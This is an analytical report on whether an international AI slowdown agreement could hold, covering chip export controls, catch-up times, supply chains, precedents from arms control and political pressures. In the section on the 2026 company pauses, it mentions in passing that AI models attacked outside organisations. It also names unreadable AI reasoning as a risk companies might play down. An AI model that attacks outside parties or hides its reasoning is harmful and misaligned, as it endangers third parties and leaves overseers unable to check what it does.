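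Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its engineers, data and electricity would make little difference during a slowdown. Chinese laboratories struggle to attract researchers from the United States, and extra power is no use without chips to run on it. An opinion article in The Brussels Times gives electricity more weight, because China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States and can connect data centres with less local opposition. Qian's argument seems right for a slowdown of a year or two, but over ten years China could make many more chips, and its ability to power them would then be an advantage.

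### Closing the rental route

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict large rentals of compute to Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives these companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because American officials think chips sent there are especially likely to end up with Chinese companies.

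ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as the extra time China needs to reach a given amount of frontier compute. Every 10% of rented compute that the rule actually blocks adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require blocking about half of the rented compute. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can copy methods, distil models or steal weights.

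It is far from certain that the rule will stop half. It exempts compute used only to recommend content, and the operator of the two largest rental sites in Malaysia earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform. Officials could read that exemption narrowly or very broadly. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and notes that the rule doesn't yet cover Chinese companies renting inside the United States. Prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is suspected of passing some to China.

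Still, the controls have had some effect. The department returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200 chips without approving them. Those chips would provide about as much compute as China rents in total. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

### If China stayed outside

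Amodei expects the democracies to slow down while China continues. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

China would take somewhat longer to catch up than in the simplest case, according to a rough calculation from compute shares. If China has a fifth of the American compute, its own research would run at about 45% of the American pace in Gan's model, in which a quarter of the compute means half the pace. It would run at 29% under the AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower. If China has still kept a steady six-month lag, the rest of its progress must have come from learning from the United States.

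With those figures, China would catch up about nine to ten and a half months after the United States stopped. If the United States continued at half its old pace, China wouldn't overtake it at first, but the American lead would shrink to between two weeks and two months. If China then doubled its compute, its own research would run at 49% to 63% of the old American pace, and in nearly all of that range it would overtake the United States.

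Chip controls are therefore more valuable during a slowdown than before it. By the same two rules, losing all of the rented frontier compute would slow China's own research by roughly 18–27%. But controls also give China a reason to build its own supply of chips, and they can't protect a lead that depends on secrecy. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China's lag would disappear almost at once, although it would still need enough chips to use the model widely.

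### If one smaller state stayed outside

A smaller state that has never trained a large model could download the best open-weight one and start only months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, so using such a model needn't cost much either.

Going further would be much harder. Abecassis and colleagues counted 79,000 H100e in all the G7 countries except the United States. By the two rules above, a state with a fifth of that and no way to buy more would do research at about 12% or 4% of the American pace of late 2025. Starting six months behind, it would need about four to thirteen years to pass a frontier that everyone else had frozen. If the others continued at even a quarter of their old pace, it would never catch up.

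Money is another obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues expect that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the chip cluster for it about $20.6 billion. They argue that no single mid-sized country could pay for a frontier programme year after year without something like a wartime economy.

A small state that hosts other people's chips could support far more research than its own laboratories do if it seized the data centres or let an outside developer rent them. ChinaTalk estimates that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e in the first ten months of 2026, probably for Chinese tenants. An agreement would have to cover such hosts from the beginning, even if they had no AI companies of their own.

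Members might put pressure on states outside the agreement with measures like those in the American rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists what the United States may do to countries that tolerate evasion, including restricting imports from them and making it harder for them to buy American technology. Such threats would work better if China made them too.

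### If both powers joined and everyone else was free

The United States and China together have about 90% of the compute counted in the shares above. The rough rules support Scher and colleagues' guess that, if both stopped, the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up. If the other G7 countries pooled their 79,000 H100e and started six months behind, they would take about two to four years to catch up.

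States outside the agreement could shorten the wait by buying more chips. Abecassis and colleagues point to five planned European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips by 2027. At the chip speeds used for the MIRI draft's thresholds, one site could complete a training run as large as GPT-5's in about eight days, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute. All five would increase the group's counted compute more than sevenfold and cut the wait to about eight to ten months, measured against the American pace of late 2025. American companies have added many chips since then, so matching their present pace would be harder.

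A pooled programme could also recruit the researchers it needs. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. More of them might move abroad if an agreement closed their projects. The citation figures come from a proposal for such a partnership, so its authors have reason to stress that it is feasible. The proposal gives less attention to how hard it would be for a dozen governments to agree on a budget, a site and a chief scientist.

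European governments might prefer to join the slowdown. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing in September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. But The Brussels Times complains that Europe had no part in the American–Chinese talks. If the two powers wrote the rules alone and kept the best existing models for themselves, other countries would have a stronger reason to build their own. Offering access to those models, as Plan A does, weakens that reason.

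### The suppliers who would have to take part

Any outsider that wants to catch up needs chips, and their production depends on a few countries:

- Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.
- South Korea makes most of the fast memory attached to them, and Samsung also manufactures chips.
- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the smallest circuits.
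- Japan supplies other essential machines and chemicals.
- The United States designs most of the chips and makes much of the software and equipment.

Taiwan and South Korea would matter most in the first few years, because they could stop supplying finished chips immediately. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, and Samsung began pausing shipments to several Chinese companies after the November rule. If the Netherlands or Japan stayed outside the agreement, other states outside it could buy their chipmaking machines, but would have to build and equip a factory before they benefited, which usually takes several years. In a longer slowdown, those machines would be just as important as Taiwan's chips.

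The Dutch and Japanese governments don't always want the same limits as Washington. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes a proposal in the US Senate to compel them to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. They might find an agreement that included China easier to accept, because they would be helping to enforce limits on both the United States and China, but they would lose sales in both countries.

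A state cut off from all these suppliers would probably need a decade or more to replace them, about as long as Scher and colleagues allow for rebuilding a dismantled chip industry. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2006, but chipmakers began using the technology for mass production only around 2019. A country copying the machines would already know that the method works, but it would also have to reproduce the lenses, light sources and memory that other firms supply.

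China already designs AI chips and can manufacture them with older machines, though at greater cost and in smaller numbers. In a slowdown of one to three years, the chips it already has, rents or smuggles in would matter more than new factories. A ten-year slowdown that left China outside would give it time to build much of its own supply, and the embargo would then do little to slow its research.

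## Political and economic pressures on an agreement in force

An agreement can collapse even if nobody cheats and no outsider catches up. A government may decide that the slowdown costs too much, or a new leader may not want it. The AI Futures Project gives about a 50% chance that an agreement would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, based on one author's supplement on what the group calls deal decline. Friedman reports the figure as roughly 48%. Governments have never made this kind of agreement, so there is no record of similar cases to check the forecast against.

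### What even odds mean in years

If the annual risk is constant, a 50% chance of failure over ten years means a 6.7% chance each year, and a 48% chance means 6.3%. The table also shows the effect of adding the separate 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal within ten years.

| Years after signing | No political breakdown | No breakdown and no successful covert project |
|---|---|---|
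| 1 | 93% | 91% |
| 3 | 81% | 76% |
| 5 | 71% | 63% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 16% |

An agreement that faces both risks has an even chance of lasting at least 7.6 years. If the parties plan to end it after ten, it will last about six and a half years on average.

The last column assumes the two risks are independent, which they probably aren't. A government that suspected a secret project might withdraw before anyone proved it existed, and a forecaster could count the collapse as either kind of failure. The chance of lasting ten years would be 50% if every covert-project failure were also a political breakdown, and 30% if the two never overlapped.

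A constant risk is also unrealistic, because a new leader can reverse a country's policy within weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 3% in an ordinary year but 20% in a year when a new American president takes office, which happens twice in ten years. The agreement still has a 50% chance of lasting the decade. But it has a 91% chance of lasting three years under the president who signed it, compared with 81% if the same ten-year risk were spread evenly. A slowdown of one to three years could fit inside a single presidential term, so it may be more likely to last than the ten-year estimate suggests.

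The estimate also includes agreements that degrade without ending, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Its latest review conference closed on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York* names a different trigger for each failure: a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, the war in Ukraine in 2022 and a paragraph about Iran in 2026. Yet the treaty has been in force since 1970, and nearly every country still belongs to it.

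If half of the failures in the 50% estimate were of this milder kind and got no worse, then after ten years there would be a 50% chance of a healthy agreement, a 25% chance of a weakened one and a 25% chance of none. A weakened agreement might still slow AI down. But if inspections lapsed while the limits stayed in force, a government that obeyed the limits would no longer know whether its rival did.

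### How earlier agreements ended

The table lists five agreements that restrained rival powers and have since ended.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 13 years (1923–1936) | Japan gave notice because it wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Under 3 years (1958–1961) | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
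| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | 31 years (1988–2019) | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| Iran nuclear deal | About 2 years (2016–2018) | A new American president withdrew |
| New START on long-range nuclear weapons | 15 years (2011–2026) | It expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |

Three of the five agreements lasted more than ten years. That fits the 50% estimate, but with so few cases it would also fit a true survival rate from about 15% to 95%. The list also leaves out agreements that are still in force, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it makes arms control look more fragile than it is.

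In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues analysed a much larger collection of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. They recorded how closely each agreement was monitored, not how long it lasted, so the study doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with the AI estimate.

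Wan and colleagues think that nothing slows the collapse of an agreement without enforcement when trust declines. But inspections didn't keep the agreements in the table in force. The INF Treaty, New START and the Iran deal all had inspectors, and those in Iran were reporting that the country had kept its promises when the United States left the deal. Inspections can remove the fear that the other side is cheating, which is one reason for leaving, but they don't help when a government dislikes the terms.

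The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain could keep. Japanese leaders accepted this ratio at the time, but by the mid-1930s the navy and its political allies had turned against it. The treaty's members had also shifted much of their naval rivalry to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. An AI agreement that froze the American lead could provoke the same resentment in Beijing. One that limited only training could likewise push competition towards whatever remained legal, such as using far more computing power to run existing models.

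The test moratorium was informal and had no inspectors. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it must have been preparing during the moratorium. Two years later, the same countries signed a treaty, still in force, that bans all tests except those underground. So a breakdown needn't be permanent, although AI developers might need less than two years to do irreversible damage.

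### How far an AI deal would resemble them

An AI slowdown would cost governments tax revenue and companies profits, so its supporters would have to keep justifying those losses. Most arms agreements, by contrast, save money. The naval treaty spared governments the cost of more battleships, and the INF Treaty got rid of missiles that were expensive to maintain.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, is a closer precedent in that it restricted a profitable product. It has lasted almost forty years, partly because chemical companies could sell substitutes. Plan A offers AI companies something similar, since they could keep selling better models as the ceiling rose. Under MIRI's halt, they could sell only existing models and specialised tools. The banned models would also be worth far more than the legal ones, which was never true of the ozone-damaging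 chemicals and their substitutes.

AI changes faster than missile technology, so an AI agreement would also need more frequent revision. A missile treaty can use the same definitions for thirty years, but the AI limits would need to change every year or two as training became cheaper, and the parties could argue over each change.

The old agreements may be a hopeful comparison in one way. Wan and colleagues found that the most durable inspection systems began when rivals stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to discover it. Governments that feared superintelligence enough to sign Plan A would be in much the same position.

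### Profits that companies would give up

Under both Plan A and the MIRI draft, companies could keep selling existing models, so they would mainly lose growth. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year and its investors expect that to rise by 50% annually. If the agreement keeps revenue flat, the company falls short of expectations by $25 billion in the first year and about $330 billion in the fifth. The pressure to end the agreement would therefore grow even if nothing else changed.

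Much of the money for data centres would already have been spent when the agreement began. Owners could use chips meant for training to run models for customers instead, but they would probably have to charge less because many companies would be doing the same. One commenter on Plan A expected a huge stock market crash if governments dismantled the chip supply chain, but did not expect huge effects outside the AI industry. After such a crash, any sign that the agreement might end would raise the price of AI shares, so shareholders would still gain if the agreement failed.

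Companies have worked against arms limits before. In 1929 the lobbyist William Shearer sued three American shipbuilders for unpaid fees. He had boasted of helping to wreck a 1927 conference on further naval limits, though the quarrel between Britain and the United States over cruisers probably did more damage. His case still shows that firms may pay to undermine an agreement after governments have accepted the principle of limits.

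AI companies would have more influence than the shipbuilders because regulators would need their expertise. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, another supplement to Plan A, describes what happens if only company employees can see the latest research. Officials deciding whether a new method is safe must then rely on those employees, whose firms profit if it is approved. A series of such approvals could weaken the limits without any government violating the agreement. The supplement expresses more concern about poor regulation than about covert projects.

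Secrecy would also give companies a motive to persuade officials that a risky method they had developed, such as AI reasoning that people can't read, was less dangerous than it sounded. Plan A's open research should reduce this kind of lobbying. But it would also remove the leading companies' main advantage over competitors, so they might lobby to restore secrecy instead.

### Wars, armies and the balance of power

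An unrelated war can damage an agreement that is otherwise working. Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine, and the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed because of the same war. A crisis over Taiwan would be the greatest danger to an AI agreement, because it would set the two main parties against each other and threaten the supply of chips.

Armed forces, which already rely on AI in combat, would also want better systems than the limits allowed. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, killing 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation that blamed out-of-date information in the Maven Smart System, an AI platform the Pentagon uses to process intelligence. Such a disaster might strengthen public support for limits on AI, but generals could argue that it showed the need for more capable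 systems.

Differences in economic growth could upset the balance of power even if both armies obeyed the limits. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would be about nine times what it was at the start, and the United States could easily overpower China. Even if the two economies started at the same size and grew by 80% and 70% a year, one would be about 77% larger than the other after a decade. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

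Limits on industry might keep the two economies in step, but they would turn an agreement about AI research into one about industrial growth. The slower country could demand tighter limits on the faster one, and each government would have to explain to its people why they couldn't build more factories. The two governments would have reason to argue about the balance of power even if nobody was developing dangerous AI.

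### New leaders and fading memories

A new government often rejects its predecessor's policies, whether or not they are working. NIPP, the institute that published Dodge and Hochberg's paper, gives the example of the Biden administration's rule to control the worldwide spread of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

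An agreement signed in 2029 would have to last through new American presidential terms starting in 2033 and 2037. A new president could withdraw even if the agreement were a formal treaty, since American presidents withdrew from both the missile defence treaty of 1972 and the INF Treaty without asking the Senate. China changes leaders less often, but Xi Jinping will turn 87 in 2040, so the agreement might well have to last through a succession there too, and a new Chinese leader would have no personal stake in Xi's promises.

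Supporters would also find the agreement harder to justify as time passed. If an AI-caused disaster had led governments to negotiate it, some people voting ten years later would have been children when the disaster happened. The more successful the agreement was, the fewer frightening incidents there would be to remind voters of the danger, and the more easily opponents could say it had been exaggerated.

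The long pause in nuclear testing shows that restraint can become a habit. The United States last carried out a nuclear test explosion in 1992, and only North Korea has openly done so this century. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* still expects that Congress and the public would substantially oppose a president who wanted to resume testing. It also warns that an American test would probably lead other countries to test as well.

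The established nuclear powers give up little by not testing, because they can maintain their weapons with computer simulations and data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. Governments that agreed not to build superintelligence would give up more each year if it came to look safer and more profitable. The test ban therefore shows that a norm can outlast the fear that created it, but not that it would do so when governments have such strong incentives to break it.

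### Whether prosperity would hold the deal together

Plan A relies on economic growth to keep people patient, but growth might be slower than in the scenario. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts something more like 30–60% a year than the scenario's 80% or so, even with weaker restrictions. Over five years, an economy would grow to 3.7 times its original size at 30% a year, 10.5 times at 60%, and 19 times at 80%.

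Even the lowest of these growth rates would be far beyond anything a large country has experienced, so what people receive may matter more than the exact rate. Someone who has lost a job may not feel better off even if national output has tripled. The scenario's payments to every citizen would help if governments agreed on them early and kept making them.

Delayed medical cures could divide opinion on the slowdown even in a rich society. If doctors expected superintelligence to cure a disease within months, patients with that disease would stay ill through every extra year of delay, and some might die. The public would easily see and sympathise with these patients, while the people the slowdown protected would not know it had protected them. Plan A's expert-level AIs would already be curing some diseases, which might make people more willing to wait for the remaining cures.

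### What could make an agreement stronger

Public opposition to AI could keep politicians committed to a slowdown. Concern already crosses party lines in the United States, where Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right have both warned about AI's domestic effects. If AI threatened most people's jobs, a candidate who promised to end the limits might lose votes.

But people oppose AI for different reasons. Someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby may not want Chinese inspectors in American laboratories either. They would also have no reason to support Plan A's rapid construction of new data centres. Workers who want to keep their jobs might prefer a complete halt. Opposition to AI would therefore make it harder to loosen the limits, but it might also make it harder to keep a particular deal with China.

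Domestic laws would make a sudden withdrawal harder. Companies would still have to obey them after a president withdrew from the agreement, at least until Congress or the courts intervened. Friedman would design the legislation to survive changes of leadership and combine it with outside dispute resolution, withdrawal periods and concessions that governments can reverse. Reversible concessions could reassure a nervous government, but they would also make it easier to leave. Governments that distrust each other may need them at first and less so later.

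Better verification would mean fewer false alarms and fewer successful cheats. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that, with open research, a company or government planning an illegal training run in a monitored data centre could not predict how outsiders would analyse its records. A small, overworked group of auditors might be much easier to fool. The extra scrutiny could expose regulators who were letting legal data centres go too far, but it wouldn't reveal hidden ones.

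These improvements would take time, so the agreement might be most fragile at the beginning. If the annual risk of political breakdown stayed at 6.7% for three years and then halved, the chance of lasting ten years would be 64%, compared with 50% if the risk never fell.

### Companies that paused in 2026

Some AI companies briefly stopped part of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

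These pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models had attacked outside organisations. They show that a developer with strong commercial reasons to continue can still stop some of its work when it thinks its own systems are unsafe. But their length is very weak evidence of how long a treaty would last. The companies meant to resume once they had better safeguards, so the planned end of a two-week pause does not suggest that a treaty would fail that quickly. The pauses also covered only part of each company's work, and no rival had promised to stop at the same time.

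Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An international agreement should solve this problem, because if it covered all the serious competitors, none of them could use competition as an excuse not to pause. But if an outsider began to catch up, governments might add the same kind of exception to the agreement.

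### What remains of the delay after a breakdown

Compute overhang makes the delay gained shorter than the agreement, and a simple formula shows by how much. Suppose superintelligence would have arrived *R* years after the signing if there had been no agreement, and that nobody makes any progress while the agreement is in force. Suppose also that growing compute doubles the speed at which research could proceed every year. If the agreement lasts *D* years, the remaining work then takes

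log₂(1 + (2ᴿ − 1) / 2ᴰ) years

If *R* is 1.5 years and *D* is three years, the remaining work takes about 3.6 months, the same as in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause. The table shows the delay gained, in years, when *R* is two years.

| Agreement lasts | Research speed would double every year | Research speed would double every two years | No chips added during the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
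| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 5 years | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 10 years | 8.0 | 8.1 | 10 |

The accumulated chips can cancel at most two years of delay, because development would have taken only two years without the agreement. A ten-year agreement therefore loses about a fifth of its delay, while a one-year agreement loses more than half. An agreement that collapses early produces little delay and then loses most of it.

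The restart could bring superintelligence sooner than if there had been no agreement only if the agreement itself sped up the building of chips. Tom Davidson worries that Plan A could do this, as thezvi reports. Destroying the new data centres would return the parties roughly to the situation in the table's last column, but they would have to do it during the crisis that had ended their cooperation.

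A pause planned to last ten years and facing both the political and the covert-project risk would gain an average delay of about 4.9 years, if research speed would otherwise double every year. This estimate assumes that any failure restarts an open race from the original starting point. The delay would be shorter if a covert project had already come close to superintelligence, or if the parties had allowed some progress during the pause, as Plan A does.
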